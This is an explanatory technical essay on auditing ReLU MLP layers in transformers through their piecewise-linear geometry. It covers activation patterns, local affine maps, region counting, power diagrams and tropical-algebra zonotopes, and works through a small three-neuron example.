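# Can the piecewise-linear geometry of ReLU networks make MLP layers auditable?

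## What an MLP layer computes and what an audit of it must show

The units in a ReLU network pass positive numbers through unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. The network therefore computes a piecewise-linear function. Its input space splits into flat-sided regions, and within each region the network multiplies the input by a fixed matrix and adds a fixed vector. In principle, anyone with the weights could write out the whole computation as a list of regions with a formula for each. Such a list would be useful for AI safety because people could check everything a component does instead of only a sample of its behaviour.

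This section is about the MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers of transformers, the kind of network behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) noted that MLP layers hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. They left these layers out of most of their analysis because they had made much less progress on them than on the rest of the model. *Secret mixtures of experts inside your LLM* (Boix-Adsera, 2025) still described the MLP as one of the least understood parts of the architecture.

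### From a token to the layer's output

A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds to tens of thousands of numbers. Each layer computes an update from the vectors and adds it back to them. A token's vector at any depth is therefore the sum of its starting vector and the updates from all earlier layers. This running sum is called the residual stream. Attention layers, which move information between tokens, alternate with MLP layers, which process each token's vector separately using the same weights at every position. If an MLP layer's input contains information about neighbouring words, an earlier attention layer must have added it.

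Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of AI models, give the standard form of the layer:

MLP(x) = W2·σ(W1·x + b1) + b2

Here x is the token's vector, usually after a rescaling step. The matrix W1 has one row for each neuron. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the entries of x, using the weights in its row, and adds its entry of b1. The function σ then acts on each sum separately. W2 has one column for each neuron. The layer multiplies each column by its neuron's value after σ, sums the scaled columns, adds b2, and adds the result to the residual stream. An MLP layer typically has about four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions.

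In the original transformer, σ was ReLU, the function max(0, z). A neuron is on when its sum is positive, and it then outputs the sum unchanged. Otherwise it is off and outputs zero.

Most current language models use gated units, which have largely replaced both ReLU and its smooth relative GELU. *Prox* (2026) names SwiGLU, the gated unit in Llama-3 and Qwen3, as the most widely adopted. The output of a gated layer curves, while the output of a ReLU layer is linear within each region, so a region-by-region account is exact for ReLU layers but needs adapting for the others.

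### Three neurons and seven regions

A layer with two inputs, three neurons and one output is small enough to write out in full:

f(x, y) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(y) − ReLU(x + y − 1)

From here on, x and y are single numbers, the two entries of the input vector. The rows of W1 are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), b1 is (0, 0, −1), W2 is (1, 1, −1), and b2 is zero.

At the input (2, −0.5), the three sums are 2, −0.5 and 0.5, so the neurons for x and for x + y − 1 are on and the neuron for y is off. The output is 2 − 0.5 = 1.5. At the nearby input (2.1, −0.6), the sums are 2.1, −0.6 and 0.5, so the same two neurons are on, and the output is 1.6. As long as no neuron switches on or off, we can delete the neuron that is off and remove the ReLU from the other two, which gives x − (x + y − 1) = 1 − y. This formula matches the outputs at both points. It is an affine map, meaning a matrix multiplication followed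 by adding a fixed vector. With a single output, this is a weighted sum plus a constant.

The list of which neurons are on and which are off is the activation pattern. *Constraining the outputs of ReLU neural networks* (2025) records it as a string of ones and zeros, which for both inputs above is 1 0 1. A linear region is a full-dimensional set of inputs that share one activation pattern. "Full-dimensional" means that in the plane the set has some area and is not just a line or a point. (Some papers instead merge neighbouring regions that have the same formula, but for f the two definitions agree, because no two of its regions share one.)

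The three neurons switch on or off along the lines x = 0, y = 0, and x + y = 1, which cut the plane into seven regions.

| Pattern (x, y, x + y − 1) | Where | f(x, y) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 0 0 | x and y negative | 0 |
| 1 0 0 | x positive, y negative, x + y below 1 | x |
| 0 1 0 | x negative, y positive, x + y below 1 | y |
| 1 1 0 | x and y positive, x + y below 1 | x + y |
| 1 1 1 | x and y positive, x + y above 1 | 1 |
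| 0 1 1 | x negative, x + y above 1 | 1 − x |
| 1 0 1 | y negative, x + y above 1 | 1 − y |

Three neurons allow at most eight patterns, and here the eighth, 0 0 1, cannot occur because two numbers that are both zero or less cannot add up to more than 1. So the number of neurons only sets an upper limit on the number of regions.

The region with pattern 1 1 0 is a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the other six regions surround it and extend to infinity. The surface is continuous, with creases at the borders, because the formulas on either side of a border agree along it. For instance, the formulas x + y and 1 are equal on the line x + y = 1.

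If the inputs are only ever 0 or 1, f is a logical OR, which outputs 0 when both inputs are 0 and 1 otherwise. For inputs that are zero or more, it is a capped sum, x + y up to a maximum of 1. Neither description holds when an input is negative. At (5, −3), for example, f outputs 4, while the capped sum would be 1.

### Why MLP layers resist inspection

Without σ, the layer would reduce to (W2·W1)·x plus a constant, because two matrix multiplications in a row are equivalent to one, and one could audit the layer by studying that single matrix. But removing σ changes what the layer computes. Without its three ReLUs, f becomes x + y − (x + y − 1), which is 1 everywhere. This is the correct formula in only one of the seven regions, the one where every neuron is on, and it gives no information about the other six. Elhage and colleagues had the same problem with MLP layers, although they could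 multiply matrices through attention layers once they held the attention pattern fixed.

Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, also blame the neuron-by-neuron nonlinearity. They trained models with a gated layer that omits it, so each neuron computes the product of two weighted sums. Standard linear algebra can then recover structure from the weights alone. This is an argument for building different models, and it doesn't directly help with auditing a ReLU layer that is already trained.

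The other approach is to work out what activates each neuron and what its column of W2 does downstream, then build an account of the layer from these parts. This works only if individual neurons have clear meanings, and often they don't. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) studied a one-layer transformer whose MLP had 512 ReLU neurons. They described this kind of model as, in some sense, "the simplest language model we profoundly don't understand". One of its neurons responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Neurons that respond to unrelated inputs like these are called polysemantic.

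The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, the hypothesis that a model represents more features than it has neurons and so spreads each feature over several of them. Barez and colleagues note that this remains a hypothesis for large language models. Bricken and colleagues also give a small calculation that explains polysemantic neurons without superposition. Suppose a model has one neuron, which can only be on or off, and four equally common, mutually exclusive features, each followed by a different token. If the neuron switches on for the first feature alone, the model can predict the next token with certainty a quarter of the time and otherwise must split its probability evenly among three tokens, for an average loss of ¾·ln 3, about 0.82. If the neuron switches on for the first feature or the second, the model always splits its probability between two tokens, and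 the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. Training to predict the next token therefore favours the neuron with two meanings. This is consistent with Bricken and colleagues' failed attempt to train readable neurons by forcing very few to be active at a time.

Research from 2026 is more encouraging. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that about a hundred MLP neurons are enough to control a model's behaviour on a standard test of subject-verb agreement. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) compared neurons with the units of a transcoder, a wider, sparsely active layer that researchers train to imitate an MLP layer with more readable parts. Neurons were about as readable as transcoder units when judged by their strongest activations, but noticeably less readable when judged by samples from the full range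 of their activations.

That last result is awkward for anyone who wants to combine readable neurons with exact geometry. A ReLU neuron switches at zero, so the borders between regions lie where its activation is weakest, and a label that fits only its strongest activations says little about where the borders run. (The neurons in that comparison were gated ones, so for ReLU layers this is an extrapolation.)

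### Four tests for an audit

"Audit" has several meanings in AI. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) uses it for a qualified party's examination of an organisation, its records and its claims. *AuditBench* (2026) uses "alignment auditing" for the search for hidden or unintended behaviours, and provides 56 models with planted behaviours for practice. A single layer needs a narrower definition. Here, an audit describes what the layer computes and checks that a stated property holds on a stated set of inputs.

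An audit should show this much because behavioural tests can confirm that a capability is present, as Barez and colleagues put it, but verifying that one is absent requires analysing the model's internals. So does guaranteeing behaviour beyond the inputs people tested. For example, someone who tested f on every combination of 0 and 1 would report that its output never exceeds 1, but it does at (5, −3).

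An audit in this sense has to pass four tests:

1. **Exactness:** the description matches the layer exactly, or with an error of known size.
2. **Coverage:** it holds for every input that matters.
3. **Size:** a person or a program can handle it.
4. **Checkability:** someone can check a stated property against it.

An approximate description can still be reasoned from if it comes with a worst-case error. For example, "f adds its two inputs" is exact in the triangle and false elsewhere, but on the unit square (both inputs between 0 and 1) it is never off by more than 1, with the largest error at (1, 1). An average error is much weaker evidence, because a small average can hide a rare large error, which may be the case that matters for safety. Barez and colleagues propose five dimensions for judging work on model internals: faithfulness, completeness, stability, causal validity and human interpretability.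 These overlap with the tests above, but the formulas for completeness and causal validity average over inputs, which suits research into how a behaviour arises but does not provide a guarantee for every input.

To show coverage, the auditor must say which inputs matter. For f, "capped sum" is a perfect description for some choices of inputs and a wrong one for others. For an MLP layer inside a transformer, the auditor could choose all possible vectors, which is far too many, or only the vectors that some text would produce, a set that nobody knows how to describe simply. The choice mattered when Boix-Adsera trained small substitutes to imitate the middle MLP layer of Pythia-410M, a small open language model. Some were ordinary MLPs and others were mixtures of experts, which contain many little MLPs but run only a few on any given input. On vectors from real text, the mixtures matched the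 layer as well as the ordinary MLPs did while using fewer active neurons. On random vectors with the same mean and covariance, that advantage almost disappeared. So a description of a layer may be compact because of regularities in the data, and an unusual or hostile prompt may not have those regularities.

The full list of regions has perfect exactness and coverage by construction, and for f it takes seven rows, but its size becomes a problem in larger layers. Each added neuron doubles the number of conceivable patterns, and the 512 neurons of the layer that Bricken and colleagues studied allow more than 10^150 of them. Many cannot occur, and finding out how many do takes mathematics and measurement. *REALM* (2026), which builds simplified models out of ReLU networks, starts from the premise that the exact partition can be too fine-grained to interpret, and merges regions into a few larger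 ones, which sacrifices exactness. A program can handle far more rows than a person can, so whether a list is too long depends on which of them has to use it.

A description can be easy to read without being precise enough to check a claim. Suppose the claim is that f never exceeds 1 on the unit square. Apart from its edges, the square meets only two regions, with formulas x + y (where x + y is below 1) and 1, so two rows of the table are enough to prove the claim. Without the restriction to the square, the claim is false, because the row with 1 − y covers points where y is arbitrarily negative. "It's an OR gate" is much easier to read than the table, but it isn't enough to decide either case. In a language model, it is also hard to find a property worth checking at the level of one layer. "The model will not help with a cyberattack" is a statement about long stretches of text, whereas a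 layer only adds vectors to a sum.

Current interpretability results tend to do well on size and less well on the other requirements. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) searched the language model Llama-3.1-8B for small groups of neurons that do the same job across many prompts. One group of six neurons, spread over six layers, makes words that begin with a vowel more likely after the article "an". They compared the model's next-word predictions before and after removing neurons, using KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities agree. When they removed the six neurons, the median divergence was 4.99. When they kept those six and four others that are important on a large share of all prompts, and removed the rest of the 86,016 neurons in those layers, the median was 0.053.

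Ten neurons is a manageable number. But the error is a median over 8,000 sampled prompts, with no bound on the worst one, so the result guarantees nothing about the next prompt ending in "an". Coverage of ordinary text is also low. Using all the groups they found, Shilov and colleagues could account for at least one layer's contribution to the prediction on 10.3% of held-out prompts, and for at least twelve layers' contributions on 3.3%.

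## Writing the layer as one affine map per region

For f, we could read the seven formulas off a drawing of three lines. A larger layer has too many input dimensions to draw, but a short calculation gives the formula that applies at any chosen input and the borders of the region where that formula holds.

### The local map and its inequalities

The calculation starts from an input x and has four steps:

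1. Compute the sums W1·x + b1 and record which of them are positive.
2. Write this activation pattern as a square matrix D. It has a 1 on the diagonal for each neuron that is on, a 0 for each neuron that is off, and zeros everywhere else.
3. Replace ReLU with D. The output becomes W2·D·(W1·x + b1) + b2, which multiplies out to W2·D·W1·x + W2·D·b1 + b2.
4. Write one inequality for each neuron. If the neuron is on, its sum must be above zero, and if it is off, its sum must be zero or less.

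Step 3 is exact because multiplying by D keeps the positive sums and sets the others to zero, as ReLU does for this input. Every input with the same pattern has the same D, so the formula from step 3, the local affine map, holds throughout the region that the inequalities describe.

For f at the input (−1, 3), the three sums are −1, 3 and 1, so the pattern is 0 1 1. W2·D is then (0, 1, −1). Multiplying this by W1 gives (0, 1) − (1, 1) = (−1, 0), and multiplying it by b1 gives 1. The local map is therefore 1 − x, as in the table of seven regions, and the output is 2. The region is defined by x ≤ 0, y > 0 and x + y − 1 > 0. The first and third inequalities imply y > 1, so y > 0 is redundant and the region has only two edges.

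Sattelberg, Cavalieri and colleagues (2023) point out in *Locally linear attributes of ReLU neural networks* that the local matrix is also the Jacobian, the table of derivatives of each output with respect to each input. Standard machine-learning software computes derivatives automatically, so finding the local map for one input takes little computation even in a large layer.

The matrix W2·D·W1 is harder to read than to write down, because in a layer with 1,000 inputs, 1,000 outputs and 4,000 neurons it has a million entries. It is a sum with one term for each active neuron (the neuron's column of W2 times its row of W1), so it is simpler when few neurons are active. The map also applies to the token's vector only after the rescaling step, and that step is not affine.

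### Several layers, and why later borders bend

The same replacement works for a stack of ReLU layers, with one matrix D for each hidden layer. Barua, Ahmed and Begum (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of ReLU Neural Networks Through Piecewise-Affine Mapping*, write out the result for two hidden layers:

output = W3·D2·W2·D1·W1·x + W3·D2·W2·D1·b1 + W3·D2·b2 + b3

Here D1 and D2 hold the patterns of the two hidden layers, and W3 and b3 are the weights and bias of the final linear map. The second layer's inequalities come from its own sums, which we write in terms of x using D1.

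First-layer neurons switch along flat borders, like the three lines of f, but a later neuron's border can bend. Suppose we add a second-layer neuron to f that switches on when f(x, y) is above 0.5. The new neuron's border is the vertical line x = 0.5 where f equals x, the diagonal x + y = 0.5 where f equals x + y, and the horizontal line y = 0.5 where f equals y. These pieces join into one path that comes up from below, turns at (0.5, 0), crosses the triangle, turns again at (0, 0.5) and continues left. Both turns are on borders of first-layer neurons, because the formula for f changes only at those borders. The path cuts three of the seven regions in two, so the network now has ten.

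Balestriero, Cosentino and colleagues (2019), in *The Geometry of Deep Networks*, give a formula for the angle θ of such a turn in a network's decision boundary:

cos θ = |α·α′| / (‖α‖·‖α′‖)

The vectors α and α′ hold the coefficients of x and y in the border's equation on either side of the turn. At (0.5, 0) they are (1, 0) and (1, 1), so the angle between them is 45 degrees. The biases affect where the turn happens but not its angle.

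The matrix product above does not describe a whole transformer, because the attention layers between its MLP layers multiply parts of their input together. A single MLP layer has only one set of neurons, so all its borders are flat.

### Splines and power diagrams

A spline is a function made of simple pieces. Someone who fits a spline to data usually has to choose both the pieces and the places where one gives way to the next. Balestriero and Baraniuk (2018), in *Mad Max*, connected neural networks to a type of spline that needs only the first choice. A max-affine spline is the largest of several affine functions:

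s(x) = max over r of (α_r·x + β_r)

Each piece applies wherever it is the largest, so the slopes α_r and offsets β_r determine the partition. A ReLU neuron is a max-affine spline with two pieces, 0 and w·x + b. Balestriero and Baraniuk stack such splines, one for each neuron, into a max-affine spline operator. They prove that a large class of networks, including those with leaky ReLU, absolute values or max-pooling, are chains of these operators. For any given input, the chain's output is an affine function of that input, which agrees with the calculation using D.

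Every max-affine spline is convex, meaning its value halfway between two points is never above the average of its values at those points. The function f is not convex, because W2 has a negative entry. Its value at (0.5, 0.5) is 1, while the average of its values at (0, 0) and (1, 1) is 0.5. So the operator describes the layer up to its ReLUs, and W2 then acts as an ordinary matrix, which adds no new borders.

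Balestriero and colleagues then showed that the partition of a layer is a power diagram. The more familiar Voronoi diagram divides a space by assigning each point to the nearest of several centres. A power diagram also gives each centre μ_r a number rad_r, and it assigns x to the centre for which this quantity is smallest:

‖x − μ_r‖² − rad_r

A ReLU layer has one centre for each conceivable pattern. The centre μ_r is the sum of the rows of W1 for the neurons that are on in that pattern, and rad_r is ‖μ_r‖² plus twice the sum of those neurons' entries of b1. Substituting these into the formula gives ‖x‖² minus twice the sum of w_i·x + b_i over the same neurons. Since ‖x‖² is the same for every pattern, the pattern with the largest sum gives the smallest value and is selected. That pattern must include every neuron for which w_i·x + b_i is positive and exclude every neuron for which it is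 negative, so it is the activation pattern of x.

At (−1, 3), for example, the pattern 0 1 1 has centre (1, 2) and rad 3, so its value is 5 − 3 = 2. The next lowest value is 4, shared by 1 1 1 and 0 1 0. The diagram also rules out the impossible pattern 0 0 1. That pattern has the same centre as 1 1 0, (1, 1), but a rad of 0 instead of 2, so its value is 2 higher at every point.

The power diagram is of limited practical use to an auditor, because the inequalities already describe each region. A region's centre isn't a typical member of it, and can lie outside it, as the centre (1, 2) does for pattern 0 1 1. But the diagram does show how closely the regions depend on each other. Changing one neuron's weights moves the centre of every pattern in which that neuron is on, and Balestriero and colleagues conclude that it is generally impossible to modify one region without changing any others.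 Someone who edits the weights to fix bad behaviour in one region therefore has to check the other regions again.

### Six definitions of a linear region

In *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025) found six definitions of a linear region in common use. They gave an example network that has between 3 and 7 regions, depending on the definition. It computes max(−y, min(0, −x)) using two inputs and two hidden layers of three neurons each.

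| Definition | What counts as one region | Count |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Activation region | All inputs with one activation pattern, even if they form only a line or a point | 7 |
| Proper activation region | An activation region with full dimension | 5 |
| Convex region | One piece of a division into as few convex pieces as possible, each with a single formula | 4 |
| Open connected region | A largest possible connected open set with one formula | 3 |
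| Closed connected region | A largest possible connected closed set of full dimension with one formula | 3 |
| Affine region | All inputs with one formula, connected or not | 3 |

The network has only three formulas. The output is 0 where x is negative and y is positive, −x where x is positive and y is larger than x, and −y everywhere else. The −y part covers 225 degrees around the origin, so it isn't convex. Dividing the plane into convex pieces therefore requires splitting that part in two, which gives four pieces in total. Neurons also switch inside the −y part without changing the formula, and they cut it into three, which gives five pieces in total. Two more activation patterns occur only where y is exactly zero, one on each half of that line.

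The connected and affine definitions agree here, but not always. Another function in the same work has nine open connected regions, eight closed connected regions and seven affine regions. The function f has seven regions under all six definitions.

These differences have led to mistakes. For example, Stargalla and colleagues note that an algorithm Wang published in 2022 does not produce the closed connected regions the paper describes. They ask researchers to state which definition they use, but do not recommend a single one.

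Here, "linear region" means the proper activation region, which is the best choice for an audit. An auditor can find the activation pattern by running one input, and the weights then give the region's inequalities directly. The region is always convex, so a linear program (a standard method for optimising a linear function subject to linear inequalities) can find the largest output in it. The pattern also shows which neurons were active, which matters for explaining the computation as well as its result. Leaving out the thin sets loses nothing, because the formula of a neighbouring full-dimensional region also holds on its edges, but the auditor should include those edges when checking a property.

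This choice makes the list longer when the same formula appears in several rows, which rarely happens in a single MLP layer. When an input crosses one neuron's border, the local matrix changes by that neuron's column of W2 times its row of W1, and this is zero only if the column or the row is zero. *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (2024) assumes that neighbouring regions always have different slopes in deep networks too, and describes exceptions as having measure zero (roughly, randomly chosen weights would never produce them). That claim is too strong, because if every neuron in the second layer is off on both sides of a first-layer border, the output is constant on both sides, and small changes to the weights need not alter this.

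### Programs that write out the regions

*Regional, Lattice and Logical Representations of Neural Networks* (Preto and Finger, 2025) presents a program that exports a whole network as a list of regions with a formula for each. It handles ReLU networks whose inputs lie between 0 and 1 and whose output is clipped to the same range. The program tries every combination of on and off ReLUs, layer by layer, and uses linear programs to discard combinations whose inequalities contradict each other.

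Preto and Finger ran it on 1,100 networks with random weights. The longest list had 1,852 regions and came from a network with five hidden layers of ten neurons. With 50 neurons there are more than 10^15 conceivable patterns, so nearly all of them cannot occur for any input in the unit cube. Networks with 50 neurons in ten layers of five had at most 228 regions, but they also had five inputs instead of ten, so the difference may not come from the network's shape alone. These networks are tiny and untrained, and Preto and Finger expect the lists to become too long for real ones.

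A list of regions and their formulas can also be written as a single expression. For example, f is min(x + y, 1) on the unit square. Preto and Finger build such expressions by taking the maximum of several minimums of the formulas. This works if the list has what they call the lattice property, which means that for any two regions i and j, some formula in the list is no higher than formula i throughout region i and no lower than formula j throughout region j. Only one of the 1,100 networks lacked this property, and splitting regions further fixes such cases.

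An auditor can then translate the network into Łukasiewicz logic, in which a statement can have any truth value from 0 to 1. If two statements have truth values x and y, then "one or the other" has the value min(1, x + y). This is exactly f on the unit square, so the description of f as an OR gate is precise for every input there. The auditor can then write a property in the same language as the network and check it by logical methods. Schlüter, Nolte and colleagues developed another exact format, the typed affine decision structure, also for verifying and explaining ReLU networks.

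Barua and colleagues' method, Re3, needs less computation because it computes the local map only for inputs that someone supplies. They trained networks with one hidden layer (8 neurons), two (8 and 4) and three (16, 8 and 4) on five tabular datasets, and counted the regions that contained data points.

| Data | Regions visited in training: 8 neurons | 8 and 4 | 16, 8 and 4 | Test regions absent from training (16, 8 and 4) |
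| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Iris flowers | 12 | 17 | 35 | 2 of 11 |
| Wheat seeds | 26 | 33 | 52 | 8 of 25 |
| Phone motion sensors | 66 | 116 | 1,226 | 86 of 722 |
| Diabetes survey | 14 | 30 | 1,456 | 77 of 1,035 |
| Spam emails | 195 | 357 | 1,981 | 235 of 507 |

The local maps reproduced the networks' predictions without error. They were also identical in 50 repeated runs, while the rankings of important inputs from LIME and SHAP, two popular explanation methods that rely on sampling, changed from run to run. The maps are repeatable because the method has no random step, so their repeatability doesn't show that the explanations are more useful.

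The last column is more of a problem for an audit. In the largest spam network, almost half of the regions that test emails visited had contained no training email. An auditor who had collected every local map from the training data would have no formula for those regions. The problem was worse for images. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, networks that read the pixels directly used between 9,921 and 9,996 regions, nearly one for each image, so a list of their local maps would be exact but too long to serve as a summary.

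### How far an input can move before the map changes

At (−1, 3), the local map of f is 1 − x. If we lower y to 1, the input crosses the border x + y = 1 and the true output becomes 1, but the map still gives 2. For a single layer, we can calculate this error exactly. The true output is the map's value plus, for each neuron that has switched, its column of W2 times the absolute value of its sum at the new input. Here one neuron has switched, with a sum of −1 and an entry of −1 in W2, so the true output is 1 below the map's value. The error is small just past a border but has no upper limit further away.

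An auditor with a second input in mind can simply put it into the inequalities to see whether the map still applies. To cover all small changes at once, the auditor needs the distance to the nearest border. Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, give the distance from an input to the border of neuron i:

|w_i·x + b_i| / ‖w_i‖

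The smallest of these distances is a safe radius, since no neuron can switch while the input moves less than that. At (−1, 3) the distances are 1, 3 and 1/√2, so the radius is about 0.71, although the region extends much further in some directions. *Flat oceans* (2026) warns against measuring along one direction and treating the result as a radius, which can overstate the safe distance. From (−1, 3), an input that moves straight up never reaches a border, and one that moves left or right reaches a border after a distance of 1, but the nearest border is about 0.71 away, diagonally down and to the left.

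Barua and colleagues measured these distances for 30 test flowers, after rescaling each feature so that one unit was one standard deviation. In the network with a single hidden layer, only 8 of the 30 flowers could move half a unit in any direction without changing their pattern. For the network with three hidden layers, they report 2 of 30 and a median distance of 0.109. The figures for the deeper networks are not reliable as input distances, though a single MLP layer doesn't have this problem. For a neuron after the first hidden layer, they divide by the length of its own weight vector, which gives a distance in the space of the previous layer's outputs. If the earlier layers double the size of every change, a border that appears to be 0.2 away is really 0.1 away in the input. The correct calculation divides by the length of the gradient of the neuron's sum with respect to the original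 input, then takes the smallest distance over all the neurons.

In language models, how far a token's vector can move before neurons switch seems to depend heavily on its massive activations, a few entries that are orders of magnitude larger than the rest. Fahradyan and colleagues estimated that about 2,483 neurons, over all layers, switch within a small neighbourhood of an input to Pythia 160M, a small language model. The count rose to 3,256 when they set the six largest entries to zero, but only to 2,518 when they zeroed six random ones. Because Pythia's neurons use the smooth GELU, which has no exact borders, they counted neurons whose input sum changes sign. Massive activations occur mainly at the start of a text and at full stops and line breaks, so they probably do less to limit switching for ordinary words.

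## Rewriting the layer in tropical algebra

The activation pattern at an input gives the formula that applies there and the inequalities that bound its region, but not the formulas for other regions. Tropical algebra combines the formulas for all regions into one expression and turns that expression into a solid shape with a corner for each region. An auditor can then study the layer by studying the shape.

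### Arithmetic with maximums

Zhang, Naitzat and Lim (2018), in *Tropical Geometry of Deep Neural Networks*, use three operations:

- Tropical addition takes the larger number: a ⊕ b = max(a, b), so 3 ⊕ 5 = 5.
- Tropical multiplication is ordinary addition: a ⊙ b = a + b, so 3 ⊙ 5 = 8.
- Tropical division is ordinary subtraction: a ⊘ b = a − b, so 3 ⊘ 5 = −2.

Since x ⊙ x = 2x, a weight in ordinary notation becomes a power in tropical notation. For example, the affine function 2x + y − 1 is the single term (−1) ⊙ x² ⊙ y. A tropical polynomial is a tropical sum of such terms, so it is the maximum of several affine functions, which Balestriero and Baraniuk call a max-affine spline. ReLU(z) is the tropical polynomial 0 ⊕ z.

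Brackets multiply out as in school algebra, because a + max(b, c) = max(a + b, a + c). But there is no tropical subtraction, since the larger of two numbers doesn't determine the smaller. Multiplying a maximum by a positive weight gives another maximum, as in 2·max(x, y) = max(2x, 2y), but a negative weight turns it into a minimum. Networks with negative weights therefore need tropical rational functions, each of which is one tropical polynomial divided by another, or F − G in ordinary notation.

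### A ReLU network as a difference of two convex functions

For a single layer with one output, finding F and G only requires sorting the neurons by the sign of their entry in W2. In the three-neuron example, the neurons for x and y have positive entries and the neuron for x + y − 1 has a negative one, so f = F − G with

F = ReLU(x) + ReLU(y) = max(0, x, y, x + y)

G = ReLU(x + y − 1) = max(0, x + y − 1)

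In tropical notation, F is (0 ⊕ x) ⊙ (0 ⊕ y), and multiplying out the brackets gives its four terms. Both F and G are convex, although f is not.

A real MLP layer has many outputs, and each needs its own pair. An auditor might instead choose one direction in the residual stream, perhaps one that a later component reads, and measure how far the layer pushes along it. The result is again a single number, and the neurons divide into those that push forwards and those that push backwards.

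Zhang and colleagues prove, one layer at a time, that deeper ReLU networks have the same form. Suppose the layers so far output F − G, where F and G are now vectors of tropical polynomials, and let A and b be the next layer's weights and biases.

1. Split A into A₊ − A₋. The matrix A₊ keeps the positive entries of A, and A₋ holds the absolute values of the negative ones, so neither has a negative entry.
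2. Multiply out A·(F − G) + b and group the terms as (A₊F + A₋G + b) − (A₊G + A₋F). Call the first bracket H and the second G′. Each adds up convex functions with non-negative weights, so both are still maximums of affine functions.
3. Apply ReLU, using the identity max(H − G′, 0) = max(H, G′) − G′.
4. Set F′ = max(H, G′). The new layer's output is F′ − G′, which has the form we started with.

The induction starts from the input itself, which is x − 0.

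Their main theorem requires whole-number weights, because the powers in a polynomial are whole numbers. They argue that this loses little generality, since one can approximate the weights by fractions and multiply through by a common denominator. In a network with several layers, the later biases need a higher power of that multiplier, because the scaling accumulates. They also prove a version for real weights, whose terms they call signomials. Brandenburg, Loho and Montúfar (2024), in *The Real Tropical Geometry of Neural Networks*, call the whole-number condition an artifact of the distinction between polynomials and signomials, and an auditor can ignore it.

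The converse of the theorem also holds, so every tropical rational function is the output of some ReLU network. We therefore can't tell from the tropical form alone what training does to a network, and any simplification has to come from the particular weights.

### The zonotope of the three-neuron layer

Each term ax + by + c of a tropical polynomial in two variables gives a point (a, b, c). Charisopoulos and Maragos call the smallest convex solid that contains all these points the extended Newton polytope. The ordinary Newton polytope is its projection onto the (a, b) plane, which leaves out the constants c.

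The shape for a tropical product is the Minkowski sum of the two factors' shapes, the set of all points formed by adding a point of one to a point of the other. A ReLU neuron has two terms, 0 and w·x + b, so its shape is a line segment from the origin. Adding neurons is tropical multiplication, so the shape for their sum is a Minkowski sum of segments, called a zonotope.

The three neurons of f give segments from the origin to (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (1, 1, −1). The sum of these segments is a slanted box with eight corners, one for each subset of the neurons. The box represents F + G, the sum of all three neurons, and each corner is a point of F's shape plus a point of G's shape.

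| Corner | Pattern | Term of F | Term of G | F − G |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (0, 0, 0) | 0 0 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0, 0) | 1 0 0 | x | 0 | x |
| (0, 1, 0) | 0 1 0 | y | 0 | y |
| (1, 1, 0) | 1 1 0 | x + y | 0 | x + y |
| (2, 2, −1) | 1 1 1 | x + y | x + y − 1 | 1 |
| (1, 2, −1) | 0 1 1 | y | x + y − 1 | 1 − x |
| (2, 1, −1) | 1 0 1 | x | x + y − 1 | 1 − y |
| (1, 1, −1) | 0 0 1 | 0 | x + y − 1 | never occurs |

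At an input (x, y), the value of a corner's term is the dot product of the corner with (x, y, 1), and the corner with the largest value gives the activation pattern. Because the last entry is always positive, a corner directly below another point of the solid never has the largest value. The corner (1, 1, −1) lies directly below (1, 1, 0). The other seven corners are on the upper hull, the part of the surface visible from above, and each corresponds to one of the seven regions. The power diagram contains the same information. The first two coordinates of a corner are the centre for its pattern, and the third is the sum of the active neurons' biases.

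Zhang and colleagues use this match to bound the number of regions from the numbers of inputs and neurons, as do Charisopoulos and Maragos (2018) in *A Tropical Approach to Neural Networks with Piecewise Linear Activations*. With a second hidden layer, the shape is no longer always a zonotope, because step 4 takes a maximum. The shape for the maximum of two functions is the smallest convex solid containing both of their shapes.

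### Decision boundaries

A tropical polynomial bends wherever two or more of its terms tie for the maximum. These points form its tropical hypersurface, which in the plane is a network of line segments and rays.

Suppose a classifier outputs "yes" when f is above 0.5. Its decision boundary is the set where F = G + 0.5. At any such point, a largest term of F equals a largest term of G + 0.5, so the boundary lies inside the hypersurface of max(F, G + 0.5). This function expands to max(0, x, y, x + y, 0.5, x + y − 0.5). It simplifies to max(0.5, x, y, x + y), because 0 is always below 0.5 and x + y − 0.5 is always below x + y.

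The hypersurface of this polynomial has five pieces. Three of them are where 0.5 ties with x, with x + y and with y. Together they form the bent path that a second-layer neuron added to f in the earlier example. The other two are the rays y = 0 with x above 0.5, and x = 0 with y above 0.5. Two terms of F tie on these rays, but the classifier's output is the same on both sides. So the hypersurface contains the boundary but can be larger.

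Real tropical geometry, the branch Brandenburg and colleagues work in, removes the extra pieces by tracking signs. If we mark the terms of F with a plus and the terms of G + 0.5 with a minus, the boundary consists of the pieces where a plus term ties with a minus term.

Most of their work concerns the space of possible weights rather than the input space. They divide the weight space by how the classifier labels a fixed dataset, and study the sets of weights that make at most a given number of errors. For a linear classifier on linearly separable data, each set is connected. For classifiers with more linear pieces, a set can be disconnected, so every path between two equally accurate classifiers may pass through classifiers that make more errors. These results are relevant to training but are of little help in auditing a finished layer.

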